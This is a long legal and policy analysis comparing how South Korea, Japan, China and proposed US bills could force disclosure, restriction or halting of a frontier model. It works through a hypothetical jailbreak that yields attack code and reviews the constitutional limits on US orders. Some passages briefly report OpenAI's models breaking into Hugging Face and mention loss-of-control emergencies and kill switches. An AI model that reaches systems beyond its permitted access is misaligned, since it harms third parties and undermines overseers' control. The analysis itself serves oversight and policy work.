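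A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would require these reports within seven days of a serious incident, within one month of a new risk or a material change, and once a year.

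The one-month deadline could cover a jailbreak that nobody has exploited yet, which a company probably doesn't have to report in the EU or the three US states. But a month is a long time if criminals are looking for the same flaw. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, the software industry's lobby group, asked the ministry to postpone it until work on revising the law was finished (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026)).

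### What the Korean ministry can demand and order

The ministry's power to investigate comes from Article 40, a late addition to the bill. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause* reported that a parliamentary subcommittee dealt with it in one day. If the ministry suspects a breach of the safety or labelling rules, it can inspect a company's premises, examine its records and compel the company to hand over data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. It is less clear whether officials could insist on testing the model themselves, which the EU's rules expressly allow, including access to the model's weights.

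If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says this includes the power to suspend a service that threatens safety. Such an order would work as a halt order for a jailbroken model, but only if the ministry could identify a violation. As in the EU, identifying one could be hard if the developer had tested its model properly and reported the jailbreak at once.

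The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for it: disobeying an order, failing to tell users that a service relies on certain kinds of AI, and failing to appoint a required local representative. The list doesn't include neglecting the safety duties, so the ministry would have to order a developer to comply and could fine it only for disobeying that order. Cooley adds a fourth ground, refusing an inspection. If the Forum's shorter list is complete, a company could refuse an inspection without being fined unless it also disobeyed an order.

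### Whether the small fine matters

The Korean fine of about $20,000 would not influence a frontier developer's decision about a profitable model, because a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much about every 16 seconds. Before the law took effect, Min argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that it was weak.

The order could still matter because it would put an official finding of a violation on record. Korean banks and hospitals would probably hesitate to keep using a service that the government had ordered stopped. A domestic company such as Naver, which has about 63% of the Korean search market, would find it hard to defy the ministry openly, but a foreign developer with few Korean customers could ignore the order and pay the fine.

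The government may also be reluctant to confront an American company. Park writes that Seoul has carefully considered the views of large US technology companies because of its alliance with Washington, possible trade disputes and its need for their technology. The government acted faster against a Chinese company, though under a different law. In February 2025 the privacy regulator announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the DeepSeek app over possible breaches of data protection law, which also provided the quickest way to act in Italy.

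As in the EU, daily fines would put more pressure on a company than a larger single one.

### The grace period

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, ending no earlier than 22 January 2027. Until it ends, the ministry will impose no fines in ordinary cases and will investigate only in exceptional ones, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds "national damage" to the exceptions. A jailbreak that could shut down hospitals might qualify, but probably only after someone had used it. The grace period is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry could presumably drop it in an emergency.

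Industry had pressed for restraint. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The law may also change before the ministry makes much use of its powers. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reported that the ministry has opened an early review of the law. The government's AI strategy council, which includes Park, has already complained that the law's regulatory provisions lack clarity and enforceability.

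### Local representatives and the Korean safety institute

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year;
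- an earlier fine for disobeying one of the ministry's orders.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The representative submits the company's safety results and gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact, but cannot fix a model in California. Appointing a representative can also become a formality. Under Korean privacy law, some foreign companies appointed unrelated third parties as representatives until an April 2025 amendment required companies with a Korean business unit to appoint that unit.

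South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which Article 12 of the law provides for. It drafted the ministry's guideline on how developers should meet the safety duties, but it has no enforcement powers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, urged the National Assembly in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to authorise the institute to evaluate systems already in use. That would be sensible, because the ministry currently has the right to inspect, but the institute has the most relevant expertise and no clear mandate to test models that the public is using.

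### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage AI development and use. According to *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, an official summary from Japanese Law Translation, one aim is to make Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI.

Companies' duties are in Article 7, under which anyone who develops or provides AI products or services "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, in the government's English version (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The Act has no size threshold, so this duty applies to a small app company as well as a frontier developer. But the Act contains no penalties and gives officials no power to enter premises, demand documents or halt a service.

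Article 16 directs the government to collect information about AI and to analyse cases where misuse has infringed people's rights and interests. Based on what it learns, the government gives companies guidance and advice, provides information and takes "other necessary measures". Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* reads this as allowing officials to name a company that violates its obligations. The article does not mention naming companies, though the official outline refers to "announcement".

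The Act also set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers belong to. The headquarters can ask private companies to cooperate when it finds this particularly necessary. Its membership would give such a request political weight, but a company that refused would face no penalty under the Act. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* describes a supporting team of academics with a background in AI, who could advise officials on companies' answers.

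### The Grok complaints

The government had an early chance to try this approach in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards. She said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing changed.

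Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act allows the government to ask questions and request improvements. The Act contains no legal measures, so any would have had to come from other laws.

X had announced limits on editing images of real people shortly before Onoda spoke. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but the case is poor evidence that a request would work alone, because other governments were already using stronger powers against the same company.

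### Whether publicity works in Japan

Public naming is likely to work best against a company that sells to Japanese consumers or wants government contracts. It takes officials little effort, and they can do it without proving a breach in court. It is weaker against a developer that already has a poor reputation, or one that few people in Japan have heard of.

Publicity is also badly suited to a hidden jailbreak. Grok's harmful images were already widespread online, so discussing them publicly revealed nothing new. If the government announced that a particular model would write attack code when users reworded their requests, criminals would soon start trying different wordings. Even naming the company without describing the flaw would tell attackers whose models to test. Officials would do better to keep the matter private until the company had repaired the model, but they could then use only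 persuasion during the period when they most need leverage.

The Act requires the government to review how well the law is working and to take further measures if necessary. A serious incident could therefore lead to stronger powers, but too late for the government to use them in that incident.

### China's review before launch

China has no general AI law, and Park thinks one is unlikely. Instead, separate rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, matter most for chatbots. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but not to models that a company only develops or uses internally.

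Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The older rules on algorithms allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, expects public chatbots to pass a fuller review before launch, so registration works much like a licence.

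The developer applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its own assessment. Technical guidance from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample drawn from it. Most of the risks listed in the guidance concerned content, such as threats to the state, discrimination and violations of personal rights. A model could therefore pass by handling political questions cautiously, even if it was very good at breaking into computers.

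### How China can suspend a service

The regulator's powers continue after launch. Under Article 19, it can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. The provider must also act against any customer it finds using the service for illegal activity, and report that too. Working attack code might count as illegal content, so a developer that found the imagined jailbreak could have to report it before anyone was hurt.

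Article 21 refers most breaches to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, the regulator can warn the provider or order a correction, and it can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 also lets the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The Korean law does not give the ministry this power.

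The authorities use their enforcement powers widely. The regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules in a 2025 campaign. Such campaigns show that it can act against many small services at once, but they provide little evidence of how it would treat a leading national developer with a dangerous model.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They commit the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI and raise the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but they do not create a dedicated test for dangerous capabilities.

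### The same report in three countries

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case reports the jailbreak to each government. The model is large enough for South Korea's safety duties to apply, and nobody has used the jailbreak yet.

| | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report it? | Probably within a month, under the draft notice | No specific duty | Probably, if the output counts as illegal content |
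| What can officials demand? | Records, data and access to premises | Cooperation, with no penalty for refusing | Inspection, explanations and technical help |
| Can they stop the service? | Yes, if they find a violation | No | Yes, if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
| What if the developer refuses? | Fine of up to 30 million won | Public naming | Suspension, and possible fines under other laws |

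If the repair is cheap, the developer will probably make it in all three countries. Japan might get it soonest, because officials there can offer advice the same day without first looking for a breach. South Korea's ministry could also offer advice informally, and its grace period would make it more likely to do so.

The differences matter more if the only safe course is to take the model offline for a month. A Japanese official could ask the developer to do this and publicise a refusal. The Korean ministry would have to decide that the case was serious enough to interrupt the grace period, establish a violation and issue an order. A rich foreign company could disobey the order and pay a $20,000 penalty. The Chinese regulator could suspend the service and block a foreign provider that kept operating. A Chinese developer would also have a reason to comply because its next product would need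 the same regulator's approval.

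## Bills that would create a US regulator with power to block models

In practice, China's internet regulator keeps a chatbot off the market until officials approve it. Some American lawmakers want the US government to have a similar power over the most advanced models. Three bills, none of which has become law, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December 2026, according to his news release on Targeted News Service.

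### The three bills and their chances

The oldest of these bills is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft in June and introduced its core on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer and included outside audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

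The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, but they have not formally introduced it.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | House bill with no formal Republican backer | Bipartisan House discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |
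| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standard | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for government approval |
| How the government stops a release | It blocks the model | The Commerce Secretary blocks the model | It withholds approval |

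Little time is left to pass the three bills, which expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help. But President Trump prefers voluntary commitments and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Legislation moved slowly in 2026, even after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Following the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for a September committee vote on FRONTIER and for new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

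Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. They disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

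Also in September, Cruz blocked a separate bill that would have given a new AI Safety Board 45 days of access to models. The voluntary review in the June executive order lasts at most 30 days. If the board had used all 45 days before a launch, testing would have taken up more than half of the 11 weeks between the clearance of GPT-5.6 and the release of OpenAI's first GPT-6 models.

### Who would test, and against what standard

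SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The draft would also let the US center require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into developing them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would make the center a regulator with far more control over AI development than the EU AI Office has.

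MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that examine developers and their models. Schiff argued for outside scrutiny in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and cited social media as an industry that Congress had wrongly left to regulate itself.

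The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft behind FRONTIER, shows how such an audit might work. A licensed organisation would check whether a developer followed the rules and whether its safety measures were adequate. To be adequate, the measures would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each was.

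A valuable model could easily pass that test. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the benefits outweigh it, although many people would find that risk unacceptable. The result would also depend heavily on who estimated the benefits.

The June draft did better on reporting. It counted a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was hurt. A working jailbreak would probably qualify, whereas under the laws in California, New York and Illinois it would not qualify until someone had used it. But like those laws, the draft excluded cyberattacks carried out under meaningful human oversight from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found the jailbreak could still decide that a criminal's use of it fell outside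 that definition.

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standard, so it is hard to predict how its blocking power would be used. A developer could not check in advance what requirements its model had to meet, and officials would have little to cite in court beyond their own judgement of the danger. In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) pressed Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government. SAFE AI takes that approach.

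SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could probably have used such a rule after OpenAI's models broke in. The rule would be less help to a hospital if a criminal asked a model for code and used it to attack the hospital, because the attack would be the criminal's own act.

### Approval before release

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak shortly before launching a model and tells the government. The developer has a new filter that blocks the jailbreak's known wording, but the testers think a skilled attacker could get around it. The two sides need until 30 days after the planned launch to settle the question. Nobody is known to be using the jailbreak.

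Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, a developer needs government approval before it can release a model. Outside verifiers examine the model, and the government bases its decision on their work.

The developer therefore has to show that the filter works, and any remaining doubt counts against the developer. If the model would have earned $10 million a day, a 30-day delay costs the company $300 million in sales. Customers who wanted the model for harmless or protective work also have to wait. The delay protects the public for the whole month, even if officials are slow or undecided.

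An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would have ordered a plan for standards, certification and licensing based on the results of government tests. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 supports that comparison, though a statute would also give the company a legal decision it could challenge.

A licence is less effective against a jailbreak that appears after release, as with the model that has been on sale for a month. Officials then need a separate power to suspend the licence, and suspending it interrupts a service that people already use.

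### Release unless the government objects

SAFE AI and FRONTIER, by contrast, require the developer to put its model through evaluations but not to get a licence. If the government does nothing, the model can go on sale.

In the example, officials have to decide before the launch date that the jailbreak makes the model too dangerous. If they miss that date, the public is exposed to the model while they argue with the company. The developer loses sales if they block the model in time, as it would under a licence, until the block ends.

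SAFE AI would split the burden of proof between the developer and the government more evenly than FRONTIER would. The developer would have to produce evidence about the filter to meet the government's standards. The Commerce Secretary would then need grounds for finding the model unacceptably dangerous. FRONTIER would put more of the burden on the government because it has no binding standard for the developer to meet.

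A company would appeal after the regulator blocks its model. The Senate negotiators' plan would let it challenge the decision in federal court, and SAFE AI's sponsors promise "due process". Even if a statute doesn't provide for an appeal, a company can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision. The judge normally considers whether the agency acted lawfully and had reasonable grounds, and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a decent argument about its filter could still lose.

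Ordinary court review would still be an improvement on the June export-control order, which Anthropic could not have challenged just by arguing that officials had misread the evidence.

### A court decides first

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*).

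In the example, the government has to gather evidence, file a case and persuade a judge on both parts of the test. It might prove the "catastrophic" part if the jailbreak could disable many hospitals at once. The "imminent" part is harder to prove, because the testers have shown only that an attack is possible. If the judge refuses a temporary order, the model goes on sale and the public bears the risk during the 30 days of argument, while the developer loses only legal fees.

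The events of June explain why a developer would want a judge to approve such orders first. Before approving the export-control order, a judge would probably have asked what Fable 5 added to the danger, since other models could reproduce the reported results.

But the company's draft would make it hard to block a model, because officials would have to prove to a judge that an attack is imminent. By the time they can prove that, they may have only days or hours left to act. A model's ability to do harm is also easier to demonstrate than a criminal's plan to use it. Congress could keep the judge's role but lower the test, for example by allowing a ten-day block on evidence of a serious danger and requiring stronger evidence to extend it.

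Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording that did so. None of the three late-2026 bills overrides stronger state laws.

### The Lieu bill and shutdown orders

The three designs mostly concern new releases, but another bill covers models that are already running. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’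 under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like the other bills, it has not become law.

Under the bill, CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered. Whether a jailbreak that could disable hospitals qualifies would depend on rules that CISA would still have to write. CISA knows how to judge a cyberattack, but it is less clearly qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

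The penalties grow with time, while the EU's fines may not. A company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. If the model brought in less than $20 million of that, obeying would be cheaper from the first day. If it brought in most of the revenue, the daily penalty alone would not make obeying cheaper, although after 60 days the total would reach $1.2 billion, equal to the EU's 3% maximum.

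Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the bill would close a gap, because no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that is out of control. OpenAI's break-in, disclosed days earlier, supported his argument. The Anthropic order may be a stronger reason for a shutdown law. The government already uses export law to stop models, and it would do so more fairly under a law that specifies which emergencies justify a shutdown.

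### Objections and replies

Every version gives officials a power that they could use to help friends and punish critics. SAFE AI would give it to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president and whose department restricted Anthropic's models while leaving a comparable OpenAI model on sale. The sponsors' answer is common standards and a fair procedure, which would help because a company could show a court that its competitor had failed the same test and kept selling. But a Secretary could still examine one company more eagerly than another. Anthropic's design offers more protection because a judge has to agree first, but this would slow the response to real dangers.

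Licensing could also delay the release of safe models. Supporters can point out that OpenAI waited about 12 days to launch GPT-5.6 widely even though no licensing law required it, so the choice may be between a formal delay and an informal one. In response to the related complaint about red tape, FRONTIER's sponsors say the bill covers only developers with large research budgets (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). That exemption helps start-ups, but not the customers of the largest developers, whose models would still be delayed. A deadline would help those customers more. If a licence were granted automatically after 30 days without a decision, officials would have to object in time to block a release, and the scheme would work much like SAFE AI's.

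The government may also lack enough qualified evaluators. Under SAFE AI, placing five evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord would take 30 people. H.R. 9363 would let the US center hire half that number of technical experts, 15, outside the usual civil service rules. Private verifiers could recruit more freely and pay better, which is the best argument for the approach in MONITOR and FRONTIER. But they would draw on the same small pool of specialists and have reason to please any company that chose and paid them. Because the verifiers would be licensed, the government could remove one that approved everything.

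Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, but they see its timing as its biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, and at the recent pace OpenAI could release about seven more generations of models in those 18 months. However, a new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards. The EU also gave providers a year between when their duties began and when enforcement began.

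The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Secretary could use it in the worst cases, but would have this strongest power before most of the standards and evaluators meant to guide it are ready. For up to 18 months, the Secretary might be deciding on much the same kind of evidence as in June. Agencies had 60 days to design cyber tests under the June executive order, so Congress could reasonably ask for interim criteria for halt orders on a similar schedule.

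## Constitutional limits on US orders to disclose, restrict or halt

Even if Congress gave the Commerce Secretary clear power to issue emergency halt orders, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, a developer could challenge an order under the Constitution. The developer's chances of winning would depend heavily on what the order required. Suppose officials learn of the jailbreak in the imagined case and consider four orders.

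| Order to the developer | Main constitutional objections | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Give test results to the government in confidence | Unreasonable search | Weak, if the company can ask a judge to review the demand first |
| Publish a risk report | Compelled speech, loss of trade secrets | Weak for plain facts, strong for opinions on contested subjects |
| Stop serving the model | Restriction of speech, lack of a hearing | Moderate, but strong if officials wanted to punish criticism |
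| Do not publish the weights | Prior restraint on speech | Serious and largely untested |

Few courts have ruled on such orders to AI companies. Most of the leading cases concern other businesses, such as hotels, pesticide makers and clinics, so applying them to AI models involves some prediction.

### Giving test results to the government in confidence

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotel owners to show their guest registers to the police on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, before a neutral decision-maker had a chance to review the demand. The court said an administrative subpoena that the owner could contest before complying would have been enough.

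Congress could easily meet that requirement, for example by giving a developer two days to ask a judge to narrow a demand. The demand itself has to meet only the low standard set in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950): it must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. A request for all tests run since May on the model's ability to write attack code would comfortably meet that standard.

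Surprise inspections are riskier for the government. *Patel* allows them in real emergencies and in a few "closely regulated" industries, of which the court named only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI development has been regulated so little that it may not qualify. If officials wanted to examine the weights on a developer's computers, as the EU's rules allow, they would be safer getting a warrant or giving the company time to object.

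A developer might also argue that its test results are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data from its pesticide tests. The court said the company could claim compensation if the agency published data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted later, when the law already allowed publication.

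A confidential report largely preserves the secret, so this objection is weak unless officials publish or misuse the information. Even then, the usual remedy is payment afterwards, which would not stop officials from seeing the results.

Free speech protections are a smaller obstacle, but they can apply even to confidential reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a California rule that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. Businesses would have given the reports to the state on request, and the reports would have stayed confidential. The court objected to making businesses give opinions on which content was harmful. A model's ability to break into computers is a less sensitive subject, but the legally safest approach would still be for officials to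 demand existing test records and write the assessment themselves.

### Publishing a risk report

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts give the government more room to require commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state can compel such "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

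*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that leniency. California had required clinics run by opponents of abortion to post notices about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the *Zauderer* standard did not apply, because the notices concerned services the clinics did not offer and a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. A California law required social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made the companies take positions on politically contested questions.

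A risk report could fall on either side of these cases, depending on whether it states facts or opinions. A law should usually survive if it requires a developer to disclose a fact about its product, such as "The model wrote working attack code in 40 of 100 tests." It probably would not survive if it required the developer to say "The model poses an unacceptable risk to society," which is an opinion the developer may not share. SB 53 is fairly easy to defend because it mostly requires developers to describe their own safety practices. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as contested as "extremism", but a judge might well see a risk of mass casualties as an ordinary question of product safety.

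The trade secret objection is stronger against a published report than a confidential one, because publication destroys a secret for good. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A law that lets companies redact real trade secrets from a risk report largely avoids the problem.

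### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has tested several of these arguments against Assembly Bill 2013, a California law on training data that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post documentation about their training data online, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic explain in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gave competitors a roadmap to its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It also claimed violations of free speech and due process.

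In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the company's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. To win on that claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to post qualified as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

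The judge's ruling against xAI was not final. He wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction normally requires a likelihood of success. A developer might do better if it showed the judge a specific dataset and explained how a competitor would exploit a summary of it.

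xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side. It argued for giving governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, as it explained in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. The appeal matters beyond training data, because the same court would hear most challenges to SB 53.

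The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in the AI developer's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Whether a halt order restricts speech

An order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security. A developer ordered to switch off its chatbot could argue that the order is also a prior restraint, because it blocks millions of future answers.

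That argument assumes that a model's answers are protected speech, which no appeals court has settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use the software to create their own speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that the output is not protected because no person is communicating through it.

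The government could win even if the answers are speech, provided its order is aimed at something other than that speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. In January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, it unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court accepted that the law was a response to Chinese access to the data of more than 170 million American users, and did not depend on what those users said.

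An order to stop a model from writing working attack code resembles these cases, because officials object to what the code does to a hospital's computers. A complete shutdown would be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why a filter or a limit on cyber requests would not be enough. An order to halt a model because of its political answers would probably fail.

### Notice, a hearing and compensation

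The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives a company of liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits, courts weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how far extra safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

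The developer of a popular model stands to lose a lot, and the risk of error can be high, as the disagreement over Fable 5's jailbreak showed. A two-day exchange of technical evidence could prevent a serious mistake. But if criminals are already using the jailbreak against hospitals, two days may be too long. The Supreme Court has long let officials act first in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it approved immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, followed by a prompt hearing.

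A short halt order with written reasons and a guaranteed hearing before it expired would therefore be fairly safe from challenge on this ground. The June export order was much more vulnerable.

A claim for compensation would be weak if the government only stopped the developer from offering the model. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court said that owners of goods should know that new rules might make their property worthless. The developer would also keep the weights and could perhaps sell a repaired version. The claim would be much stronger if officials seized the weights for the government's own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court required payment when the government took part of farmers' raisin crops.

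### Why an agency needs clear authority from Congress

A developer may find it easier to argue that no statute allows the order than that the order violates the Bill of Rights. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to say clearly when it gives an agency a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used clause to push the power industry away from coal.

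The doctrine came up again in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, lets the president "regulate" imports, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Only three relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

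The ruling will make it harder to read an old statute as granting a general power to halt AI models, but it is less decisive against an order covering a single model. The Commerce Department could say that its June letter affected one company for 18 days and concerned national security, where judges are used to broad laws. Anthropic could have answered that the letter treated merely using a model as an export, and that this theory would let officials cut off foreign customers of any American model. A court would probably take that argument seriously, but no court has yet applied the doctrine to an AI model.

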